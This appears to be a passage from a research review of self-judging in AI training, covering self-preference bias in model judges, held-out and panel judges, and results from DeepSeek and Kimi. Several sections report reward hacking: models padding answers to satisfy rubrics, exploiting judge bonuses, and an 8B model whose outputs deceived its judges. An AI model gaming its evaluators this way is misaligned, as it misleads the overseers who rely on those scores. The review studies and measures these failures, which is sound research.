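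The check against human ratings showed that the judge could often recognise a good argument, but not that it could recognise a correct conclusion. Every answer in a tournament argued from the same assigned standpoint, and the logic program had checked only that the two duties conflicted, not whether one outweighed the other. The reward therefore contained little information about which verdict was right, and mostly taught the model a style of writing. The trained model used "must" and "should" more often and "because" and "although" less often. Of the style features the researchers measured, words of obligation had the strongest link with reward.

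The check also tested the judge on arguments written by people, some much better than others, whereas in training the judge compared eight answers by one model to the same prompt. Those answers were probably closer in quality, and the judge was near chance on close pairs. No person rated the model's own arguments, so the judge's accuracy on them is unknown.

The training also didn't reward the model for questioning a premise, since each prompt presented the facts of the dilemma as given. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to start from the user's premise because that takes the least effort. They did not test this directly, but an experiment without training is consistent with it. When they put four chosen example answers in the prompt, the untrained model changed its verdict with the order only 2.1% of the time and sided with both parties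 less often (26.8%). But by its own scoring, it also accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of replies, compared with 5.2% without the examples.

### Whether self-judging is the cause

The experiments differ in what they compared and in what they left untested.

| Experiment | Outside standard | What the researchers varied | What they did not test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Three paid raters per essay | Shared history, model | A different model as judge in the loop |
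| Xu and colleagues | Reference translations, word counts, maths answers and one human rater | Number of rounds, model size, source of feedback | Outside feedback without the right answer |
| De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues | Tests of order effects, sycophancy and fables | Source of dilemmas, training on private reasoning | A fixed or unrelated training judge |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Tests of stereotyping and discrimination | Instructions, model size, amount of RLHF | Scores given by the model |

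The essay experiment gives the clearest evidence that a model's scores can be wrong, because people scored the same texts with the same rubric. In the moral experiment, even a judge that scored every argument accurately could have trained a poor adviser, because good argument was not the quality the researchers ultimately wanted. Having people check a judge's scores can reveal inaccurate scoring, but a separate test of the trained model is needed to show whether accurate scores rewarded the wrong quality.

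None of the experiments establishes that scores inflate because a model is judging itself. The essay editor and its judge were always the same model, and the moral arguer had only itself as judge during training. The translators did receive feedback from another source, but that source also had the reference translation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its independence from the effect of its extra knowledge. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* reports that the inflation also occurs with other judges, which suggests that any judge with exploitable errors can cause it.

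Models do not always defend their own work. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, offered four mid-sized models corrections to drafts that had broken an instruction, such as one to write only in capitals. A program had confirmed that each correction worked. The models rejected 15.3% of valid corrections to their own drafts, while other models rejected 20.4% of corrections to the same drafts. A bias toward their own writing should have made the first figure higher. But with only 85 drafts, the study could not rule out a small effect, and it did not cover style or argument, where people would also find it harder to judge improvement.

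## How far model judges favour related models

Guey and Bougault could test for self-preference directly because a program had confirmed which corrections worked. Helpfulness can't be checked this way, so when a strong model prefers its own answers to a weaker model's, the win rate alone doesn't show whether the model is biased or its answers are better. Researchers now have several ways to separate the two, and their results suggest that the bias is real but uneven, often 5 to 10 percentage points and sometimes zero or negative, and that some earlier studies overstated it. A bias of that size could explain small gains from self-improvement but not the largest.

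### Separating bias from quality

Researchers measure self-preference as a judge's excess over an independent standard, such as human ratings. Suppose a judge prefers its relative's answer in 70% of pairs, while people prefer it in 60%. The judge exceeds people by 10 points. But unrelated judges prefer the same answers in 64% of pairs, perhaps because the relative writes at length and models like length more than people do. Only the remaining 6 points are specific to the related judge:

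(70 − 60) − (64 − 60) = 6.

Model judges can differ from people by far more than this without favouring related models. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a panel of model judges preferred stories by reasoning models in 98.3% of pairs, while people did in 55.2%. All five judge set-ups showed the same strong preference. Someone using a single judge related to one of those reasoning models could easily have mistaken the 43-point gap for self-preference.

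When everyone rates the same pairs, the human figure cancels out and the result is 70 − 64 = 6. Human ratings are still needed to interpret it. If people had also preferred the relative in 70% of pairs, the result would still be 6, but the related judge would match people exactly and the unrelated judges would be in error.

### The 2024 summaries experiment

Much of the later work responds to *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, in which Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarise news articles and then compare the summaries. The researchers had no human preferences for these pairs, but they found that any two models' preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 100%. If GPT-4 and Llama 2 each give their own summary a 60% chance of being the better one, they cannot both be right. This shows that at least one of the two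 judges is biased, but not which one or by how much.

They also tested whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could pick out their own summaries more than 90% of the time. The trained models that were better at this also favoured their own summaries more. On one of the two article collections, swapping the author labels made GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 prefer whichever summary carried their name. Llama 2's results are less informative, because it reversed 89% of its preferences when the summaries were shown in the opposite order.

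### Human ratings as the standard

At Amazon Web Services, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected 5,364 answers from nine models and had three trained annotators rate each answer on six qualities, such as completeness and faithfulness. The nine models then scored the same answers. A regression predicts each judge's score, in simplified form, as

a + b × (human score) + s (if the answer is the judge's own) + f (if a relative wrote it).

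Each judge has its own a, b and s, and each model family has its own f. A judge can therefore be more generous or less sensitive to quality than people are without counting as biased.

The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings predicted, and GPT and Claude judges also favoured related models. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than predicted. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most averages fell between 0.90 and 1, but the averages for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by only about that much.

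Noise in the human ratings could have produced part of this pattern. All three annotators agreed 81% of the time, but mostly because high scores were so common, and agreement corrected for chance was only 0.28. When the ratings are noisy, the regression corrects too little for answer quality, so the high scores a strong model gives its own better answers can look like favouritism, and a weak model such as Llama 3 8B can seem to underrate its own answers. Noise does not explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured older, weaker Claude models. The results also held when scores from a model family outside the comparison replaced the human ratings.

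### Correcting for errors on hard questions

Tasks with known answers allow a judge's choices to be checked without relying on noisy ratings. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 open-weight models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on maths, general knowledge and programming. They focused on pairs with exactly one correct answer. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own maths answer, that answer was correct about 97% of the time, but the model also chose its own answer in 86% of the cases where it was wrong.

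Both figures can be true because the model was rarely the one that was wrong. Suppose its answer is correct in 96 of 100 such pairs. If it chooses its own answer in all 96 and in 86% of the other four, it chooses itself about 99 times and is right in 97% of those cases. A judge can therefore score well on average and still miss most of its own mistakes, and self-refinement depends on finding those mistakes. Reasoning before the verdict made the judges choose their own wrong answers less often.

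But a model that gets a problem wrong may accept the same wrong answer from anyone, or it may simply be guessing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If v is the probability that the judge votes for an answer over its correct rival, self-preference is

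v(own wrong answer) − v(another model's wrong answer).

Across four earlier studies covering 37,448 pairs, only 51% of the original findings stayed statistically significant after this correction, and only 10.4% of the measured bias remained.

The older measure overstates bias because it counts every vote for the judge's own wrong answer, so a judge choosing at random would score 50%. The very small model Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 49.8% on AlpacaEval questions before the correction and −0.2% after it. Much of what the correction removed was probably guesswork rather than favouritism. Larger models kept a substantial bias. By this study's measure, Qwen2.5-72B fell from 54% to 20% on maths and from 62% to 19% on general knowledge, though it had only 20 and 50 wrong answers to test, respectively.

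The correction also reversed the summaries result. GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for those of other models. This is weaker evidence than the maths results, because GPT-5, a relative of GPT-4, judged which summaries were inferior. Two summaries can also lose to the same third summary without being equally bad.

### Pairs of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove quality differences before measuring self-preference. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 models' answers to 100 AlpacaEval prompts on a 10-point scale, and answers within 0.25 points of each other counted as equal. The researchers measured how often each model chose its own answer over an equal one in both presentation orders. They then subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the model chose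 a preselected answer when other models had written both.

Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to neutral. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%. The bias fell by 31.5% on average when the more biased models picked a winner on each of five qualities and the majority decided the overall winner.

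The baseline, as the researchers define it, cannot remove a judge's general preferences, such as one for long answers, although they say it does. It counts each pair in both directions, so it always equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders, whatever style the judge prefers. A model that writes and prefers long answers would appear to favour itself even if it liked other models' long answers just as much. Detecting this would require other judges' verdicts on the same answers.

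### Comparing judges on the same answers

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared how judges from four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) rated answers from those same families. The obvious measure of bias, how much a judge prefers its own family's answers to other families' answers, almost perfectly tracked how good each family's answers were. By that measure, Qwen looked very biased (16 points) and Yi not at all (−0.4 points).

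A better measure is how much higher Qwen's answers score with the Qwen judge than with the other judges. They scored 62.0% with the Qwen judge and 54.4% with the others, while Yi's answers scored 49.7% with the Yi judge and 42.1% with the others. Both differences are 7.6 points, so the two judges were equally biased. The average across all four families was 6.7 points, and adding human verdicts on 248 of the pairs barely changed the effect. Text from related models was also easier for the judges to predict, and accounting for this shrank the family effect by 61%. Familiar wording may be a large part of the cause, though the experiment did not vary it directly.

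Newer models still show the bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from doctors and rank all eight answers without author labels. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. With seven rivals per answer, that is about 17 percentage points of win rate. The effect was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients. No people rated the answers, but quality cannot explain the pattern, because the eight models cannot all be right that their own answers deserve a higher place.

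### Subtracting both people and control judges

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) has the design closest to the invented example. It uses 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Human annotators chose the better answer, or a tie, for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The table shows how much more each judge favoured a related model than the human annotators did, minus the same difference for six control judges.

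| Judge | Related model | Self-preference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini | +5.3 | 3.9 to 6.7 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4 | +11.0 | 8.8 to 13.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Itself | +10.0 | 8.4 to 11.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 | −7.0 | −8.7 to −5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +7.6 | 5.3 to 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3 Opus | +6.3 | 5.0 to 7.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Itself | −3.2 | −5.6 to −1.1 |
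| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3 70B | +5.3 | 3.7 to 7.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | −1.3 | −4.1 to 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3 70B | +6.2 | 4.5 to 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | +5.3 | 3.0 to 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 70B | +5.2 | 2.6 to 7.8 |

Nine of the twelve pairings show a clear bias of 5 to 11 points, and the average across all twelve is about 4 points. The bias was larger for overall quality (5.7 points) and naturalness (5.3) than for safety (1.7). However, people called about 95% of the safety comparisons ties, which left little to disagree about.

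These figures are the best available, but they have two weaknesses. Only one person labelled each pair, although someone else reviewed the label. Two of the six control judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, were also among the least reliable in the study. In 46% of its decisions, Qwen2.5-7B chose whichever answer came first, in both orders. Judges like that tend towards an even split regardless of quality, so the subtraction can overstate the bias towards a model that writes good answers, as in the example where the unrelated judges were wrong.

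Other studies have found less favouritism. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also subtracted human ratings and the verdicts of other families' judges, and none of its three families showed a significant preference. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their relatives by 3.8 and 2.6 points compared with other judges, while the Qwen judge marked its relatives down by 2.8. Favouritism also varies by task. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found little family favouritism on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, but GPT-5 heavily over-credited its relatives on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

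### How large a bias would have to be

A judge's bias can create a false gain between two versions of the same model only if it grows from one version to the next, because a constant bias helps both about equally. The bias could grow if training makes the model's answers more like the judge's. The most obvious way to do this is to fine-tune the model on the judge's own answers. Sharma and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4 to judge models trained to imitate it.

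To explain an entire head-to-head result, a judge's bias would have to equal the win rate's distance from 50%. For GPT-4's rewritten dialogue replies in Self-Refine, that distance is 24.6 points. Ordinary self-preference would not produce it, since GPT-4 also wrote the drafts. In the original self-rewarding experiment, M3 beat the SFT baseline with a 76% win rate, so a judge unrelated to either model would need a 26-point bias to produce the result. On AlpacaEval, self-preference should work against a Llama-based model, since the opponent is GPT-4 Turbo and the judge is the same model or a close relative.

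Wang and colleagues' result for Llama 3.1 70B is more exposed to this bias, because GPT-4o was used in both the training and the evaluation. The model's length-controlled win rate rose from 20.0% to 35.6%. Points are harder to gain near 20% than near 50%, so the rise has to be converted to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), before it can be compared with the bias estimates. On that scale, it equals a rise from 50% to 69%. Bias would have to add 19 points to an even match to explain the whole gain, which is more than any of the average biases measured above in win-rate points. A bias of 6.7 points, the average in *Who Judges Matters*, would explain about a third of it.

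Same-family judging therefore adds several points of uncertainty to a result, enough to cast doubt on a 5-point gain but not to erase a 25-point one. There is no standard discount to subtract, since GPT-4o-mini favoured itself by 10 points and marked GPT-4 down by 7, so the bias has to be measured for the particular judge and outputs. These estimates mostly come from models that had not trained on the judge's verdicts. Such training can teach a model to exploit the judge's errors and inflate its scores much further, as happened with the maths model trained on its own verdicts.

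## What a second model judge confirms and what it misses

By 2026, researchers commonly used a held-out judge to check whether a model had learned to exploit its training judge. They had both judges score the same answers and watched whether the scores diverged. This exposes errors that only the training judge makes but misses errors that both make, and model judges share many errors even when they come from different companies.

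### Why a widening gap is a warning

Suppose an answer has quality q, the training judge scores it q + b, and the held-out judge scores it q + c. The gap between the scores is

(q + b) − (q + c) = b − c.

If b and c are constant, training can raise or lower q without changing the gap, so a widening gap must have another cause.

A judge with a fixed preference can still have an average bias that changes during training. Suppose a judge always adds half a point to answers that contain self-praise. If 10% of answers contain it at first and 90% do later, the judge's average bias grows from 0.05 to 0.45 points. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately created this situation by training Qwen3-4B with a judge that gave a bonus for one feature, such as self-praise or particular words. They tracked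 the score without the bonus separately. In six of eight settings, the score with the bonus kept climbing while the score without it stalled or fell. In the other two, the model never learned to exploit the bonus, so a steady gap between the two scores does not prove that a judge has no exploitable preference.

The gap between the judges' scores can also widen harmlessly if their scales differ. If an improvement earns two points from the training judge and one from the held-out judge, the gap grows as the answers get better, but both scores rise. A held-out score that falls while the training score rises is a clearer warning, because at least one judge must then be responding to something other than quality.

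An answer key can replace the held-out judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen models on school maths against judges that could not see the correct answers. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the judge went from accepting 57% of the smallest model's test answers to accepting 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. Judges of similar size differed widely in how many wrong answers they accepted. Wang set each judge to accept 80% of correct answers at the start, and late in training a Qwen judge accepted 47% of wrong answers, a Llama judge 76% and an OLMo judge 89%.

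Second judges vary in how independent they are of the training judge. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) trains against Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B and evaluates with GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from the same family as GPT-OSS-20B. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) replaced GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the evaluating judge, and its method kept the highest average score. *Autorubric* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash for both training and evaluation. When GPT-5.4-mini was the judge instead, the trained model's score stayed at 0.795 but the original model's rose, so the gain shrank to about 0.02. That check covered only 81 prompts and used newly generated answers, so the change of judge may not explain the smaller gain.

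### A panel from three companies

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as mentioning a particular fact. The training judge marked whether the answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak model, in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the same answers against the same rubrics.

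Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. They counted one of these judgments as false only if all three panel members rejected it.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
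| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the score it gave the model rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. When GPT-OSS-120B was the training judge, the two scores rose together. Using a larger model to write the answers did not help. In medicine, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the 14B and 32B models also started with about 39% false credits and ended about 25 points higher.

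These percentages cover only new credits, so the 65% does not mean that most of the model's total score was false. The rate can also rise when genuine improvements become rarer, even if the number of false credits stays the same. HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by doctors, better shows how much improvement survived. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the model trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, then lost a quarter of its gain and ended at 0.277. The model trained against GPT-OSS-120B ended at 0.316. These figures imply that training against the weaker judge produced a little over half as much final improvement as training against the stronger one.

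Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits and had models sort them by cause. In 36% of cases, the criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer had only implied or left out. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea, or just the right general topic, in place of the specific claim. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three causes were almost the same.

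If a weak judge and a strong one make the same kinds of error, the panel's members may make them too. The unanimity rule would miss any false credit that even one member also gave. Both training judges are OpenAI models, as is GPT-5.4, so any leniency they share with it would lower the count of false credit. The reported rates are therefore conservative, provided the panel is usually right when it rejects something.

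The researchers compared the judges' verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each subject. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives passes and fails equal weight and has a maximum of 100. The individual panel members scored between 79 and 81, and their unanimous verdict scored about 80. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger training judge, also scored 80, while GPT-4o-mini scored 75 to 76. The stronger training judge therefore matched the experts as well as the panel did, and some of the credits it gave that were counted as errors may have been correct. Experts also disagree with each other about this much. The answers came from older GPT-4 models, so the test does not show how well the panel can grade answers from a model trained to satisfy a judge.

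### The same judges without the rubric

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three models using the rubric preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions. When the same panel compared answers without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%.

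On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. The model had apparently learned to include more of what the rubric listed, and its answers had grown to about 2.8 times their original length.

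The comparison without the rubric also reflected the researchers' choices. They instructed the judges to count false claims and to mark a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it was still a choice, much like Anthropic's decision to have its raters penalise evasive replies. Three judges from three companies agreed with each other under each set of instructions, but their verdict reversed when the instructions changed, so their agreement is little evidence that the instructions were right. No doctors compared the two models' answers.

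### Two ways of measuring the gap

Another Scale AI team used the two-judge design to test a remedy. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's answers to questions from outside the training data. The proxy-gold gap is the training judge's score minus the held-out judge's. Overclaim is the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the held-out judge rejects, and underclaim is the reverse. If all criteria count equally,

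gap = overclaim − underclaim.

After 600 steps, the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 87.7% of the criteria that earned points for the 8B medical model, and Claude accepted 48.7%, a gap of 39.0 points. Only GPT-4o-mini accepted 41.5% of the criteria (overclaim), and only Claude accepted 2.5% (underclaim). Because nearly all the disagreement was in one direction, random error by the training judge is unlikely to explain it.

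Yang and colleagues rely on the scores moving in opposite directions rather than on the size of the gap between them, because Claude may simply be stricter. In medicine, Claude's overall score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. In science, Claude's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak. Claude could have become less fair as the answers changed, but this seems unlikely because late in training the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the maximum length.

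The remedy is to leave out a random 30–50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so the model cannot keep relying on the same shortcut. For the 8B model, leaving out about half raised the average score Claude gave it late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. This slowed the decline but did not stop it, and the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak.

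The medical gains are doubtful. The largest, 3 points, came from a 4B model that scored 26.2% with half the criteria left out and 23.2% with the full rubric. A second run with half left out scored 23.1%, so the whole gain could be due to chance differences between runs. The 8B science result is more convincing because the gain was larger and leaving out 30% of the criteria produced nearly the same improvement.

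### A critic during training

A second model can also help the training judge by pointing out errors before the judge gives its verdict. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested this on competition-style maths problems, using known answers to measure the result. A model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved each problem, and in the debate version the same model also wrote a short critique of the solution. A weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes that the answer was correct, and the critic's was the share that it was wrong.

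| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key, or 45%. The larger benefit came after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the judge's verdicts grew less accurate, and the solver's accuracy fell even as its reward rose. With a critic, both kinds of accuracy held up for much longer. This matters because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training. Slower training may explain some of the difference, since the debate runs used a learning rate a quarter as high and spent half of each batch on the critic.

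The critic could exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, letting the solver reply to the critique brought accuracy almost back to the normal judge's level. Kenton and colleagues caution that on subjective questions, a judge may be much worse at telling a persuasive argument from a sound one.

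### Errors that judges share

If judges made errors independently, agreement among several of them would be strong evidence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with known preferences. The three judges were right about 92% of the time on average. With independent errors, any two of them would both be wrong on about 0.6% of pairs. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, which raises that figure to about 5%:

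0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 0.048.

The same correlation gives an estimate of how many independent judges the panel is worth. For n judges with average error correlation ρ, it is

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4.

Leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did. Adding weaker open-weight models to a larger panel of leading ones made the panel's errors more varied, but its majority verdict was slightly less accurate (91.5%) than that of the original three judges (93.3%).

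Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. A wrong label makes every good judge look wrong, which distorts the correlation most when the judges make few real errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used more reliable labels, each the majority choice of 100 people. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have done so more than 99.9% of the time. Giving more weight to the better judges hardly helped. The task is very different from rating helpfulness, but the result shows that even a unanimous panel can be wrong fairly often.

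Ordinary test questions may also understate the problem, because training pushes a model toward answers that its judge overrates, and other judges will overrate some of those answers too. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most extreme case so far. Models trained against judges that reason before scoring also scored well with a stronger judge, and one 8B model won about 90% of Arena-Hard's creative-writing comparisons under GPT-4.1 with outputs that deceived the judges.

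The researchers discovered this by reading the outputs. The scores alone would have suggested a remarkable improvement, confirmed by two other judges. But those judges were not very independent, because the training judge had learned from the reasoning of the stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, and both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 come from OpenAI. When the training judges had not learned from that reasoning, the stronger judge's scores eventually fell, which exposed the problem. A panel of judges from several companies might have caught the deception, but the shared errors that Hossain and colleagues found are a reason not to rely on one.

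### When to ask people

Human raters sometimes confirm what model judges report. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four model judges preferred the trained model's answer in 57% to 62% of comparisons. The majority of human raters preferred the trained model's answer in 50.7% of comparisons and the original model's in 8.7%. They called the rest ties. If ties count as half a win, the trained model's win rate was 71% with the human majority and 75% with the majority of the model judges. The percentages are consistent with about 150 comparisons, which is enough to establish a lead of that size. However, the raters were not experts, so they could have missed the kind of factual error that the medical models made.

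If a gain still appears when an unrelated judge scores the answers, it is unlikely to come from a quirk of the training judge. It may still come from a preference that both judges share, or from instructions that leave out part of what users need. Where correct answers are known, as in maths, researchers can check the gain directly. For advice, writing or moral questions, people have to compare the answers, and they need enough expertise to notice when a fluent answer is wrong.

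Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. For a trained model, the set should include answers the model gave late in training. The raters should also compare whole answers without the training rubric, or they will miss whatever it leaves out.

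## How developers measure such training in released models

Several companies now use a model's own judgments to train the models they release. They mostly publish scores for the finished model, which also reflect its size, its pretraining data and the rest of its training. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have released strong models trained partly on their own judgments, but their published scores don't isolate the effect of those judgments. Anthropic has run more informative experiments, changing one part of the training data at a time. It found that training on examples similar to those in a test can raise the test score without making the model behave better elsewhere.

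### DeepSeek-V3

During reinforcement learning for V3, released in December 2024, DeepSeek used fixed rules to check the model's answers to many maths and programming questions. A reward model built from V3's own supervised fine-tuning checkpoints graded answers to questions with no single right answer, such as requests for creative writing. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 also voted on answers to open-ended questions, and DeepSeek used these votes as feedback to train it. DeepSeek describes this as Anthropic's constitutional approach, although in 2022 Anthropic had used model-generated labels only for harmlessness.

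DeepSeek tested V3 as a judge on RewardBench, where it chose the preferred answer 87.0% of the time. Taking the majority of six votes raised this to 89.6%, slightly above the best Claude 3.5 Sonnet result (88.7%). The largest gain from voting was on reasoning, from 84.3% to 89.2%. Accuracy on ordinary chat stayed at 96.9%, and on harder chat it rose from 79.8% to 82.6%. Voting therefore helped less on chat questions, for which DeepSeek needed it, than on reasoning.

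DeepSeek used GPT-4 Turbo to judge V3's chat answers. V3 scored 70.0% on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 85.5% on Arena-Hard, compared with 50.5% and 76.2% for DeepSeek's previous model, V2.5. GPT-4 Turbo appears to be a held-out judge, since it comes from another company and DeepSeek mentions no role for it in training. The comparison can't show how much self-feedback contributed to the gains, because V3 is also a new and much larger model.

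DeepSeek credits the self-feedback with a significant improvement in subjective evaluations but gives no figure for it. It did measure another part of the training separately, finding that adding answers derived from its reasoning model, R1, to V2.5's training raised the MATH-500 score from 74.6% to 83.2%. A similar experiment on the self-feedback would have shown what it added. DeepSeek ran all these tests itself, but outsiders can repeat them because V3's weights are public.

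In a later study, *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), V3 scored its own answers and those of Qwen and Kimi models under three styles of prompt. Its own answers averaged between 4.92 and 5.00, and the others' between 3.67 and 4.48. The study attributes this to self-preference, but V3's answers may also have been better. Either way, scores this close to the maximum are a poor training signal. Changing the prompt moved V3's average score for its own answers by only 0.08 points, compared with 0.82 for Qwen's answers. DeepSeek's voting may have separated good answers from better ones more effectively than these scores did.

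### Kimi K2

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025. For subjective tasks, K2 generated several answers and compared them in pairs against rubrics. Some rubrics described general qualities, such as clarity, while others banned specific tricks, such as opening with praise for the user's question or explaining why the answer is good. Moonshot's data team wrote more rubrics for particular instructions.

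K2 had first learned to judge from preference data. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating the judge on tasks with checkable answers, hoping that better judgment there would carry over to subjective tasks, but it published no measurement of how far it did. Moonshot also acknowledges that the rubrics may reward overconfidence, because they penalise phrases like "I might be wrong". If the judge used for evaluation also favours confident answers, this fault could go undetected in a win rate, or even raise it.

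On a newer version of Arena-Hard, again judged by a model, K2 won 54.5% of comparisons on difficult prompts and 85.0% on creative writing, the latter the highest of the seven models compared. A high score on that test is not enough by itself, since Liu, Yu and colleagues' 8B model scored even higher by deceiving the judges.

Human votes make a similar explanation unlikely for K2. By 17 July 2025, it ranked fifth overall and first among open-weight models on Chatbot Arena, based on more than 3,000 votes. Moonshot did not choose the voters' prompts, so the ranking is good outside evidence that people liked K2's answers. But the voters compared K2 with other companies' models, not with a version of K2 trained without its own verdicts.

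Moonshot's safety tests combined automated attacks with human review and gave mixed results. On requests for help with crime, K2 passed 56% of tests using one multi-turn attack, compared with 59% for Qwen3 and 32% for a version of DeepSeek-V3. These percentages are consistent with 66 prompts, which would give a margin of error of about 12 points. With that margin, K2's score is distinguishable from DeepSeek-V3's but not from Qwen3's.

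### DeepSeek-V4

In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the same network writes answers and grades them against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains both abilities together with only a small set of human annotations. DeepSeek applied this method to specialist models, then trained the released model to imitate them, so the self-judging affected the released model indirectly.

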